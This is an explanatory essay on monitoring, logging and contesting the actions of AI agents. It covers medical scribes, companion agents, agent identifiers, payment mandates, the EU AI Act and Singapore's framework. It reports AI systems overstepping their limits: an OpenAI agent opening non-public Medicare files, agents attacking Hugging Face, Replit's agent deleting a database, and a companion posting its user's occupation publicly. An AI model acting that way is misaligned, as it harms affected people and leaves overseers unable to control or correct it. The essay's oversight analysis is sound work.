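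Apple's added warning is of limited use. A notification summary saves the reader a few seconds, but checking it against the original headlines takes longer than that, so a summary that needs checking is worse than none. The italics and the opt-in help more, because the italics let her see whose words she is reading and the opt-in limits the risk to people who accepted it. For headlines, Apple could also have shown one in full and the number of others, which requires no model.

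The episode ended in a correction because Apple's software had misquoted the BBC, which has lawyers, an audience of millions and its own news programmes to report the error. If a summary of a family's group chat had wrongly said that a relative was dead, Apple would probably have heard about it from only one customer.

### Medical scribes and links to the recording

Ambient scribes, which doctors now use to record consultations and draft medical notes, show how an interface might help people check text they didn't write. The doctor usually starts the recording, so a scribe is less independent than a dot, but nobody dictates the note or asks for particular sentences. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft.

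Some scribes link the note to its source. With the scribe from the company Abridge, a doctor can select a phrase in the draft and see or hear the part of the conversation it came from, in the transcript or the recording. If the note lists 50 milligrams of a drug, the doctor can listen to the patient stating that dose. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on the model's description of its own work, so it provides better evidence than most agents' summaries.

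A link can only start from something in the note. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 450 notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts. The study came largely from Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe.

| | Invented or unsupported sentences in the notes | Transcript sentences wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 of 12,999 (1.5%) | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.5%) |
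| Of these, serious enough to affect care | 84 | 286 |
| Serious errors per note, on average | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Would a link from the note reveal it? | Yes, if the doctor follows the link | No |

On these figures, more than three quarters of the serious errors were omissions, which a doctor could not find by clicking on anything in the note. The researchers were comparing different prompts and methods, some of them poor, so the rates don't describe a finished product, but the proportions are still informative. To catch omissions, an interface would have to mark the parts of the transcript that contributed nothing to the note. Most of those would be small talk, which the doctor would have to look through to find an omitted symptom such as chest pain.

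Doctors must also have time to use the links. Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about a tenth compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. If a note used to take five minutes, a tenth is 30 seconds, and listening to three or four extracts from the recording would take up all the time saved.

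In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-written replies to patients' messages and planted errors in four of them. The doctors sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Doctors who have just spent 15 minutes with a patient should be better at noticing a false statement about him than those in the study, but they will be less good at it by the evening, when many finish their notes.

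Doctors can't use the links to check a note against what was said if the company deletes the recording. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, which made one of the two scribes in the Los Angeles trial, erased the original audio for data safety reasons. Nabla had built its tool on Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI that sometimes inserts sentences nobody spoke. A doctor who followed a link from the note to the transcript would find the invented sentence there too, and the transcript would appear to confirm the note.

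Deleting recordings can be reasonable, because they contain some of the most private conversations people have, and a hospital that keeps thousands of them has to protect them from thieves and curious employees. But the company can choose when to delete them. A recording that is kept only until the doctor signs the note helps only the doctor. If it is kept for some weeks after the patient gets access to the note, the patient can also use it to dispute what the note says about him, instead of having only his memory to challenge a signed medical record.

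### What companion agents do while the user is away

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied agentic companions, which are AI friends or romantic partners with the memory, timers and tools of a working agent. These companions write and revise records that their users may not know about. *A Life of Its Own* reports two studies, one of code and one of people.

For the first, the researchers read the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects. Four were companions, four were assistants built from the same kinds of parts, one was both, and three were components for other systems. The researchers did not run any of the software, so the findings show what the code provides for, not how often it happens.

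Several of these systems work while the user is away. In the companion *pulse*, a timer wakes the model, which can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the software saves a short note about the interval and later gives it to the model, so the companion may mention what it "did" that afternoon. The assistant Sentient uses such intervals to merge duplicate records, resolve contradictions and sometimes update its description of the user. OpenClaw has an optional job that turns recent material into lasting memory without notifying the user, who may later notice that the agent answers differently but won't know why.

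Some of the records these agents keep about a user are guesses. Miru, a companion, stores the model's unconfirmed impressions of the user as well as her own statements, while GAIA, an assistant, accepts only her statements as evidence about her. Asking a system to forget something may not remove it, because some systems keep the old fact beside the new one or erase it only after a delay. When a reply seems to draw on memory, the user can't tell from it which kind of record was used.

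The researchers also traced what happens when a user refuses something:

| System | After a refusal or a goodbye | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | It waits longer before inviting her to another game, and pauses contact after a goodbye | The program |
| Leon (assistant) | It makes similar suggestions less often | The program, once a model has decided that she refused |
| GAIA (assistant) | It should not repeat the offer | An instruction to the model |
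| Miru (companion) | Her response becomes part of its record of the relationship | Nothing that she can see |

All four might reply to her refusal with the same polite sentence. Only someone who reads the code can tell whether the next message is impossible, unlikely or already on its way. In another companion, dylan-heartbeat, the model has to produce a particular marker to stay silent. The software sends anything else the model writes to the user's phone, so an unwanted message may not be a malfunction.

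### Users who chose not to look

Giving users more information does not ensure that they will read it. For their second study, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine described the agent as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. The women knew about the timers and memory files because they had set them up, but several deliberately left some of the results unread.

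One participant went to considerable trouble to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals. Forwarding the letters herself would have been easier, but she wanted the companion to have correspondence that she didn't see. Another let hers write diaries and lists of wishes and rarely interfered, but when it mentioned her occupation in a public forum post, she had it delete and revise what it had written. A third changed her companion's access to read-only after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection.

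They also distinguished quite precisely between what they had set up and what they saw as the agent's own decision. The woman with the email account had once mentioned a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website, which moved her. She said that she had programmed the waking, but that what it wanted to do was "something he decided at that moment". The researchers point out that this view can obscure responsibility, because a developer's default, a user's setting and a model's output all come to look like the agent's own decision.

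They derive a principle from these interviews that they call protective visibility. It holds that users need not review everything an agent writes for itself, but that records about the user and actions that affect outsiders should remain open to inspection and correction, whatever the relationship. The records include guesses, revisions and what a request to forget really removes. The actions include public posts, purchases and messages to other people.

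The principle is also appealing for ordinary agents. It is short enough for a person to use, and it would have drawn Newton's attention to the radio producer and the bookkeeper rather than the hours of searching in between. It also explains why the unread letters are a problem and the unread diary is not. The agent wrote the letters to real people, through an account the participant had connected.

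Software can't easily separate the agent's records from the user's when one sentence belongs to both. A companion's diary about a lonely afternoon is partly a record of the user's absence, and Miru's account of its own character includes how its user responded to its messages. A cautious designer would let the user inspect all of the records and decide what to leave unread, which suits the participants' habits better than hiding anything.

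For letters, the interface could show the participant only the recipients and dates, which would preserve the privacy she wanted to give her companion. But the forum post that revealed another woman's occupation would have looked innocent in such a list. Software could search outgoing messages for the participant's address or employer and alert her only to those, but it would not flag a letter that upset a pen pal. The pen pal doesn't see the agent's records, so she is protected only if the owner looks or if she knows whom to complain to.

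The principle also doesn't cover what an agent fails to do. An email agent that files a court summons among the advertisements has sent nothing to an outsider and may have recorded nothing about its owner. An agent that sorts messages should therefore list what it ignored along with what it sent.

Feng and colleagues have not built or tested an interface based on protective visibility. Their ten participants came from one social media platform and had unusual reasons for not looking at their agents' activity. A busy accountant who leaves her agent's activity unread is probably short of time rather than concerned for the agent's privacy. A shorter list would help her because she might read it.

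### Inherent failures and design choices

Some of these difficulties come with any agent that starts work by itself, while others result from decisions that Apple, Nabla or an open-source developer could have made differently. The table sorts them by the test they affect.

| Difficulty | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has no request to compare with the result | Checking | Inherent, though the agent's software can show the event and the standing rule that started the work |
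| She isn't looking when the agent acts | Time | Inherent if the agent acts alone; the designer chooses which actions wait for her |
| Many runs compete for her attention | Checking | Inherent in large numbers of agents; she or her employer chooses the number |
| The inbox omits what the agent considered unimportant | Record | Design choice, since ordinary software can list every event and what followed |
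| Someone else's name appears on the agent's words | Record and checking | Design choice |
| The company deletes the source of a note | Checking and time | Design choice, with a real cost in privacy if it keeps the source |
| The agent stores guesses about the user where she can't see them | Record | Design choice |
| An outsider doesn't know that an agent acted | Record | Mostly a design choice, since the message could say so and name a person to contact |

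Most failures of the first test result from design choices. The software that starts an ambient agent has to detect the event that triggers it, and can log that event along with the tool calls that follow. An ambient agent can therefore leave a better record than a person who handles her own email without keeping notes.

Checking is harder to repair because an ambient agent, by definition, acts without a specific request to check its actions against. It helps if the agent states what triggered each action. If it reports "Replied because the bookkeeper asked about the payment of 3 October, under your rule for routine questions", the owner can disagree with that reason, and she may realise that her rule was too broad. But she is then checking how the agent interpreted a general wish, which leaves more room for honest disagreement than checking whether it followed a request to pay a particular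 bill.

If an agent waits for its owner's approval before every consequential action, it passes the third test as well as a chatbot does, but this removes much of Chase's argument for letting it work while she is busy. The passenger whose flight the airline cancels in the evening may lose the last seat on the morning plane while a prepared booking sits in her agent's inbox. If the agent buys the seat without asking, she wakes up with a ticket but may have lost a refund she would have preferred. Horvitz's calculation can help a designer choose between these outcomes if it accounts for the near-zero chance that she will notice a mistake while asleep.

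## Records, undo and complaint when nobody was watching

When an agent buys a ticket overnight, the passenger wakes up too late to approve or refuse it. She can still try to find out what happened and reverse the purchase, and complain if she can't. A travelling companion who lost her seat may want to do the same. Whether either of them succeeds depends largely on what the companies involved set up before the agent acted.

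### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In 2024, Chan and colleagues examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible to the people and institutions around them. They set out options and drawbacks but did not urge anyone to adopt the measures immediately.

An agent identifier marks an action as an agent's work. When an agent sends a request to an airline's server, the identifier could be a header, a line of data sent with the request. It might reveal only that some agent is involved, or it might point to a particular agent and its "agent card", a file that could name the user and the companies behind the agent and list its tools and past incidents. A regulator that received reports of a financial scam could match the identifier on the payments to a card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

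In real-time monitoring, software examines an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit, and it can pause a suspicious payment until the user confirms it, as banks do. It can also compare agents with each other. Thousands of agents moving money between accounts at once could overload a bank's systems, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to keep the data, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation. But monitoring catches only what the software can recognise as a problem at the time.

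Activity logs keep some of an agent's inputs and outputs, so an investigator can later reconstruct events that nobody recognised as a problem at the time. If the agent used an airline's systems, the investigator may need the airline's log as well as the operator's, because it may show more clearly what a tool call did to those systems.

For the overnight booking, an identifier would show the airline that an agent had bought the seat, a monitor could block a fare above the passenger's limit, and a log would let her retrace the purchase in the morning, but only she would know whether she wanted to leave at 7 a.m.

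An agent can also avoid identifying itself by using a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks, airlines and other services could refuse agents without identifiers. United's ban on outside agents instead gives them a reason to hide what they are, since the airline would cancel the booking of an agent that identified itself.

Refusing unidentified agents also concentrates power. If useful services accept only agents from certified companies, people have to use those companies, even if the companies log a lot or their agents handle a less common language badly. Chan and colleagues propose voluntary standards and free tools for adding identifiers, modeled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. They acknowledge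 that voluntary standards would do little about deliberate misuse, because a scammer would not sign up.

### What companies have built since

Companies have since built some of the infrastructure. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, gives models a standard way to connect to tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol followed in April 2025 and lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. An agent that uses Agent2Agent publishes an agent card too, but this one lists the agent's skills and how to connect to it, and doesn't have to include test results or past incidents.

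Some agents now carry identifiers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, cryptographically signs its web requests so that a site can verify where they came from. The signature identifies OpenAI's product but not the customer or what she asked for.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review research and technical specifications published up to August 2026. They conclude that the two protocols help systems work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation. A protocol can define the message one agent sends to hand a booking to another, but it can't ensure that the second agent is competent or that the passenger would have agreed to the handover. They also argue that affected third parties need separate ways to receive notice, dispute an action and obtain a remedy.

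### Signed purchase mandates

For purchases, companies have gone further. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, with more than 60 payment and technology companies. Under AP2, the user cryptographically signs a record of what she authorised, called a mandate. A secret key on her phone produces the signature from the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and changing $300 to $400 in the mandate invalidates it.

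In the version Google announced, a user who is present when the agent buys something signs a cart mandate, which contains the merchant's list of items and the final price. If she expects to be absent, she signs an intent mandate beforehand. The intent mandate sets conditions, such as a price limit, and the agent may buy when it finds something that meets them. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

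A cart mandate is a good record because its details come from the merchant instead of the model's summary. It proves that someone used the passenger's key to approve those details, but not that she read them. An intent mandate proves less. Suppose she has signed one for a single seat to Denver, arriving by noon tomorrow and costing at most $400.

| Flight the agent finds | Does the mandate allow it? | Would she want it? |
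|---|---|---|
| Leaves at 7:05 a.m., nonstop, $389 | Yes | Probably |
| Leaves at 4:50 a.m., two connections, $395 | Yes | Probably not |
| Arrives at 12:10 p.m., nonstop, $180 | No | Probably |

If she complains about the 4:50 flight, the airline can produce her signature. The mandate protects her if the agent spends $900, but it protects the merchant when a purchase meets its conditions. It also covers only the purchase. The agent could turn down the airline's offer of another flight without a mandate, because doing so involves no payment.

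### What 63 public documents describe

Payment companies have an interest in recording who authorised a purchase, because they may have to refund it if it is disputed. To find out how well other controls are documented, Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about systems that can act. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they recorded whether it described a control clearly or partially, or left it unclear.

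The standard for "clearly" was high. A document that promised to keep a human in the loop counted as partial unless it made clear which actions would wait for that person. A second check by the same model did not automatically count as independent validation. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form did not count as a way to contest an action unless somebody had to review the complaint.

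| Control | Clear | Partial | Clear or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 29 |

The only clear description of how to contest an action came from a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge. The framework did not describe a running agent.

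The last column shows how much the results depend on whether partial descriptions count. Clear descriptions of tool access are more than six times as common as clear descriptions of checkpoint placement, but the difference is only a fifth when partial descriptions are included. Most of the documents mentioned review or rollback in some form but left out details that someone would need to rely on it. One person did most of this sorting, and the study doesn't estimate how often a second coder would have agreed.

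Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that described running systems in detail, so the 63 are not a representative sample. They included a document only if it covered at least one mechanism connecting a model to the outside world, which favours tool access in the count. A company is more likely to describe its complaints procedure in its terms of service than in documents like these. But when they counted the research papers and the other documents separately, the same pattern appeared in both groups.

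The audit therefore can't show that agents lack these controls, or that the documented ones work. But it suggests that a customer comparing two agents would easily learn what each can do and struggle to learn which mistakes each company can fix.

### One rebooking in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. This can reveal gaps that a list of features would miss, such as an approval step that covers payments but not messages.

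Suppose the passenger and her companion share a reservation. The airline cancels their flight at 9:47 p.m. and offers both of them seats on a 3 p.m. flight the next day. The passenger's agent declines the offer for the whole reservation, then buys her a seat on another airline. The table shows an invented log entry.

| Stage | Log entry | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Rule 4, set on 2 March: "If my flight is cancelled, get me there by noon, up to $400" | The rule covers one traveller and the reservation covers two |
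| Action | 9:52 p.m.: declined the 3 p.m. offer. 9:53 p.m.: bought one seat, 7:05 a.m., $389, nonrefundable | A summary may mention the purchase and leave out the declined offer |
| Trace | Saved the airline's email, the search results and the response to each tool call | The companion has no access to it |
| Checkpoint | None required, price below $400 | The software checks the price of a purchase but nothing before it declines an offer |
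| Validation | Confirmation matches the name, date and airports | Nobody compares the number of travellers |
| Recovery | New ticket: no refund. Declined offer: phone the airline | The 3 p.m. flight may be full by morning |
| Contestation | Reference A-7731, with a link to the operator's complaints page | The companion never receives the reference |

The companion lost her seat because nothing in the agent's log connects the passenger's permission to the effect on someone else. A buyer checking off features might still be satisfied with this agent, since its log is accurate and has an entry for every stage.

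A second model is unlikely to notice the problem if it receives the same rule and summary, since both concern one traveller. Ordinary software could compare the names on the old and new bookings and find that one was missing. Shi and DiFranzo would place a checkpoint before the change to show the exact itinerary, the final price, the affected travellers and any restrictions, but the passenger is asleep and can't review it. The agent could instead buy her seat and, if the airline allowed it, leave the airline's offer open for the companion to accept.

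Shi and DiFranzo want the strongest of these controls for actions that are hard to repair. They have not tested whether following an action in this way reduces mistakes or improves remedies.

### Undoing a command and undoing its effect

When the passenger wakes, her agent may offer to cancel the new ticket. That would reverse the purchase in the airline's system but would not return the $389 or the seats on the 3 p.m. flight. The U.S. Department of Transportation's 24-hour cancellation rule doesn't help her, because it covers only bookings made at least seven days before departure. Cancelling the ticket also won't refund any hotel room the companion has already paid for.

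Software has the same problem. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but customers may already have downloaded today's. Jason Lemkin could recover the database that Replit's agent deleted because the system had kept an earlier state. Shi and DiFranzo therefore want companies to say which consequences an undo feature can reverse, as well as which commands. The table applies their four kinds of effect to everyday actions.

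| Kind of effect | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent moves a calendar entry | Restoring the earlier version |
| Pausable | The agent queues an email | A delay before it goes out |
| Compensable | The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket | Money, or a replacement |
| Irreversible | The agent reveals a private diagnosis | Stopping the agent beforehand |

Gmail's "undo send" belongs in the second row. Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending a message, and pressing the button during that time stops it from going out, but the button can't retrieve a message already sent. A delay like this helps someone who has just noticed a mistake, but it doesn't help a sleeping passenger unless another person or program uses the time to check.

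An agent that repeats a request may buy a second ticket if the airline's server took the first payment but its reply got lost. Developers can prevent this by giving both attempts the same reference number, so that the server recognises the repeat.

An operator that can't reverse its agent's action may still be able to cover the cost. If it wants the agent to buy nonrefundable tickets at night, it could promise to reimburse the passenger when the agent goes beyond its instructions. That promise would also give the operator a financial reason to make the checks work.

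### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

The companion at least knows whose agent cost her the seat. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until 10 September, 84 days later. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal Medicare information.

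Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, received the news in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

| Period | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August | About eight weeks | OpenAI had not found the activity |
| Mid-August to 10 September | Almost four weeks | OpenAI was investigating and had not told the government |
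| 10 to 11 September | One day | Staff checked the public inbox once a day |
| 11 to 15 September | Four days | Services Australia had not yet told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 15 to 22 September | Seven days | Services Australia had not yet asked OpenAI for details |

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs and found the activity. It must have kept some record, but for eight weeks nobody had looked at the relevant part. A prompter email would have shortened the 84-day delay by less than a third. To avoid the rest, OpenAI would have needed monitoring that raised an alarm when an agent opened files it had no permission to see.

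OpenAI says it waited the next four weeks because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia knew better than OpenAI what the files contained, and with an earlier warning it could have started examining its own records in August, even though early warnings can be wrong and waste an agency's time.

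An identifier on the agent's requests might have helped both the agency and OpenAI. If the agency had noticed something odd in its records, it would have known which company to ask. OpenAI needed a better way than a public inbox to reach the staff responsible for the portal.

The government was also slow, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even so, Albanese could phone Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tell him the notification had taken "way too long", and set up a taskforce to review the incident. Someone whose records an agent had opened could not do that, and would probably not know it had happened. Because OpenAI found the activity among its training and evaluation runs, there may also have been no customer to complain to.

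### Fuller logs and surveillance

The Medicare case is an argument for keeping logs for a long time. Chan and colleagues mention that some cloud companies promise not to log business customers' use of a language model, and that Google's version of this promise allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. Here is what would have happened to a log from 18 June under three retention periods if nobody had preserved it.

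| Retention period | Log deleted on | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 21 June | Nobody had noticed anything |
| 30 days | 18 July | OpenAI's review had not yet found the activity |
| 90 days | 16 September | Services Australia had read the email but had not asked for details |

OpenAI would presumably have preserved the log once it started to investigate. An affected person cannot do this, so the retention period must be long enough for her to discover that an agent was involved and find out whom to ask.

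The log is also a detailed record of the user's life. An agent that answers a woman's email, pays her bills and books her medical appointments leaves a record of all three in one place. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more activities, information about agents becomes information about their users. Governments and companies could find it easier to watch agents than people, because much of the agents' activity passes through the few companies that run them. An employer who requires complete logs to investigate an agent's mistakes also gets a minute-by-minute account of what the employee delegated.

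One compromise is to limit access to a log rather than its contents. Chan and colleagues distinguish aggregated figures, records without names, and records that identify people, and would give each party the minimum it needs. A researcher studying agents' mistakes might get only the number of disputed bookings, and the companion might see only the entry about her seat. An investigator would have to show a compelling need for the complete trace, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

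This protects people from curious outsiders, but the operator still holds everything, and thieves can steal it. An operator can reduce that risk by deleting routine entries early. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an operator that kept the entries for those actions for a year and deleted the rest after a month would keep about 80 of every 10,000 entries after the first month.

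That rule would have failed in Australia, where the agent opened files. Software that sorts actions by whether they change anything would probably have classed this as harmless reading and deleted the entry in July. An operator would also have to keep records of access to restricted or personal information, and of anything its monitoring had flagged. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting a retention period for each class of action and preserving the relevant records when a dispute begins. That seems better than keeping everything or nothing, although it relies on the operator to predict which actions someone might later dispute.

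### Who can demand an answer

Suppose the companion does find the operator's complaints page, and the operator replies that it can't determine why the agent declined the offer. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that someone in her position would still be entitled to an answer.

Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. The agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, and over some weeks it declines so many meetings that a student goes without supervision. The student and the manuscript's author have standing to demand an answer because the professor's role obliges her to protect their interests. They have this standing even though neither of them uses the agent, and even if she can't reconstruct how it weighed their requests.

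Baum and colleagues explain standing with an idea from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, for whom a power is the ability to change someone's legal position. When the student asks, the professor becomes obliged to respond. She might justify what the agent did, or admit it was wrong but explain why she couldn't reasonably have prevented it. She might also show that the harm lay outside her responsibilities or that the agent didn't cause it. Otherwise, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. Owing an answer is therefore different from deserving blame, which depends on how good the answer is.

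They hold that she owes the answer even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that someone who could not have foreseen a harm had no opportunity to act on the reasons against it, and so owes no answer. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she wrote the agent's rules and decided how often to inspect its work. She could take precautions then against that type of harm, even if she couldn't foresee the particular case.

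Kiener's reply is persuasive as long as the professor owes only an explanation, which is a small burden and may be the student's only way to learn what happened. Requiring her to compensate for every harm she could not have foreseen would be harsher. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, so their answerability is weaker than accountability in Bovens's sense, which also requires that the person may face consequences.

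By this argument, the passenger is answerable to her companion because her rule for cancelled flights didn't mention anyone else. This assumes that people who travel together owe each other that much care. If she had written a rule to protect the companion and the software had ignored it, the provider would owe an explanation. Both may owe a full explanation, because Baum and colleagues reject the idea that one party's responsibility reduces another's. The provider therefore can't dismiss the companion by pointing to the passenger's rule. Even if both explain, the companion could still be left without a seat.

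The theory covers a single person supervising agents, and Baum and colleagues say it needs more work before it applies to institutions. It seems natural to extend it to OpenAI in the Medicare case, since the company ran the agent and could take precautions. It is harder to say who within a company is obliged to answer, or how an agency should divide its questions among several companies.

Standing is also of little use to someone who can't exercise it. Baum and colleagues accept that, to contest an action, affected people need an institution that recognises their claim and the resources to pursue it, as well as records open to inspection. They warn that written rules and regular inspections can become a ritual that gives the appearance of control. Similarly, the passenger can't meet her obligation to explain the agent's action to her companion if the operator withholds the log.

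Shi and DiFranzo would start a complaint with a reference number for the action, which the affected person can quote without access to the agent or the original request. The company should state who reviews the complaint, what evidence it keeps and what remedies it offers. It should also accept complaints from people who have no account, lack technical knowledge or don't speak the main language of the service. In the companion's case, the operator could text her at 9:53 p.m. that an agent had declined her seat, and include the reference number and a telephone number. She might then get the seat back that night, before anyone had to settle who was to blame.

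## Legal duties to keep agents' actions inspectable

An operator that texts a stranger about her lost seat is probably doing more than the law requires. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires logs and human oversight only for certain systems, and those duties do not apply yet. Singapore has written voluntary guidance specifically for agents.

### What the EU AI Act requires

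The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The law firm Steptoe reports in *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* that the European Commission considers the existing definitions broad enough to cover them. The Act's duties on logs and oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its intended use falls in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement.

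The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. If an employer screens job applications with an agent sold by a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. *Article 12* covers logging, *Article 14* covers human oversight and *Article 26* covers deployers' duties.

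| Provision | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months |

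Article 12 requires logs that help companies identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the Act doesn't specify what an entry must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified it. For the same systems, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before the deployer acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. These are the only systems for which the three articles require a human check before an action and a record of who did the check.

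Six months is a useful minimum because it is more than twice as long as Australia's government took to learn about OpenAI's agent. The employer must keep only the logs it controls, but Article 19 of the Act similarly requires the provider to keep the logs under its own control.

A rejected applicant would also learn that software was involved, because Article 26 requires the employer to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that she may also be entitled to an explanation of the system's role, and that she can complain to a national authority. The Act doesn't give her a right to sue, so she would have to sue under another law.

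These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* notes. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations among its reasons. Until December 2027, an employer that keeps no logs of its hiring agent breaks none of these three articles, though data protection or employment law may still require some records.

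### Does the Act cover an agent that books flights?

An agent sold only to book flights for consumers is almost certainly not high-risk. Annex III does not list travel booking, and the agent is not a safety component because the 2026 amendment excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience.

The passenger would have no duties under Article 26 even if the agent were high-risk, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If her employer used the agent to book business trips, the employer would be a deployer, but not of a high-risk system.

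The answer is less clear for a general assistant that can both book flights and sort job applications. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines, published by the Commission in May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An assistant that counted as high-risk because it sorted job applications would need a logging function, which would presumably also be present when it booked a flight.

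A provider can't avoid high-risk classification by adding a permission prompt. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the draft, involving a human has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Classifying systems will still be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI.

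Some of the Act's other rules do apply to the flight agent. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the amendment did not postpone providers' duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. That would help an airline employee who received a message from the agent, but not the companion, whom the agent never contacted.

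Hiring agents should reasonably face stricter rules than agents that book holidays, because losing a job opportunity usually matters more than losing a holiday booking. But Annex III classifies systems by area of use, and much of an agent's risk comes from what it can access. An assistant with access to a woman's email and bank account could send her diagnosis to a client or spend her rent money without doing anything listed in Annex III.

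### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It creates no new penalties, but organisations remain legally responsible for their agents under existing law.

The framework recommends that an organisation decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. Its examples include payments and permanent deletion of data, so it would cover the nonrefundable ticket that the EU's high-risk rules leave out. It also recommends giving reviewers requests they can easily understand instead of raw logs, and checking regularly whether their oversight still works. After deployment, it says organisations should keep monitoring and logging agents, focus most on high-risk activities, and set alerts for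 unusual behaviour.

Users' responsibility is one of the framework's four main parts. The organisation should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can use and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents should also get training, partly so that they keep the skills they need to judge the results. This approach is sensible for an accountant whose employer can pay for the training, but a passenger may get only the information.

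### Rules for the interface itself

Another approach is to regulate what the user sees. In their 2025 paper on user interfaces, Feng and colleagues point out that governments already do this in other areas. The United States, Britain, the EU and Canada, for example, require marketing emails to offer an easy way to unsubscribe. Because a button needs software to make it work, a rule about the interface can also force a company to change the software behind it.

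The 22 systems they examined ranged from commercial products such as Claude Code to research prototypes. All were open to the public or documented in detail, had an interactive interface, worked in several steps and used tools. Three of the researchers divided up the systems, read about them, watched demonstrations and tried them where possible. They collected screenshots of buttons, menus and other elements, grouped them by function, and combined the groups into six patterns.

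| Pattern | Example | Difficulties the researchers concede |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A list of the agent's steps beside the chat | The displayed reasoning may be unfaithful, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Transfer of control | Cocoa, a research prototype, lets the user assign a step to herself or the agent | Some actions may be under way or finished when she takes over |
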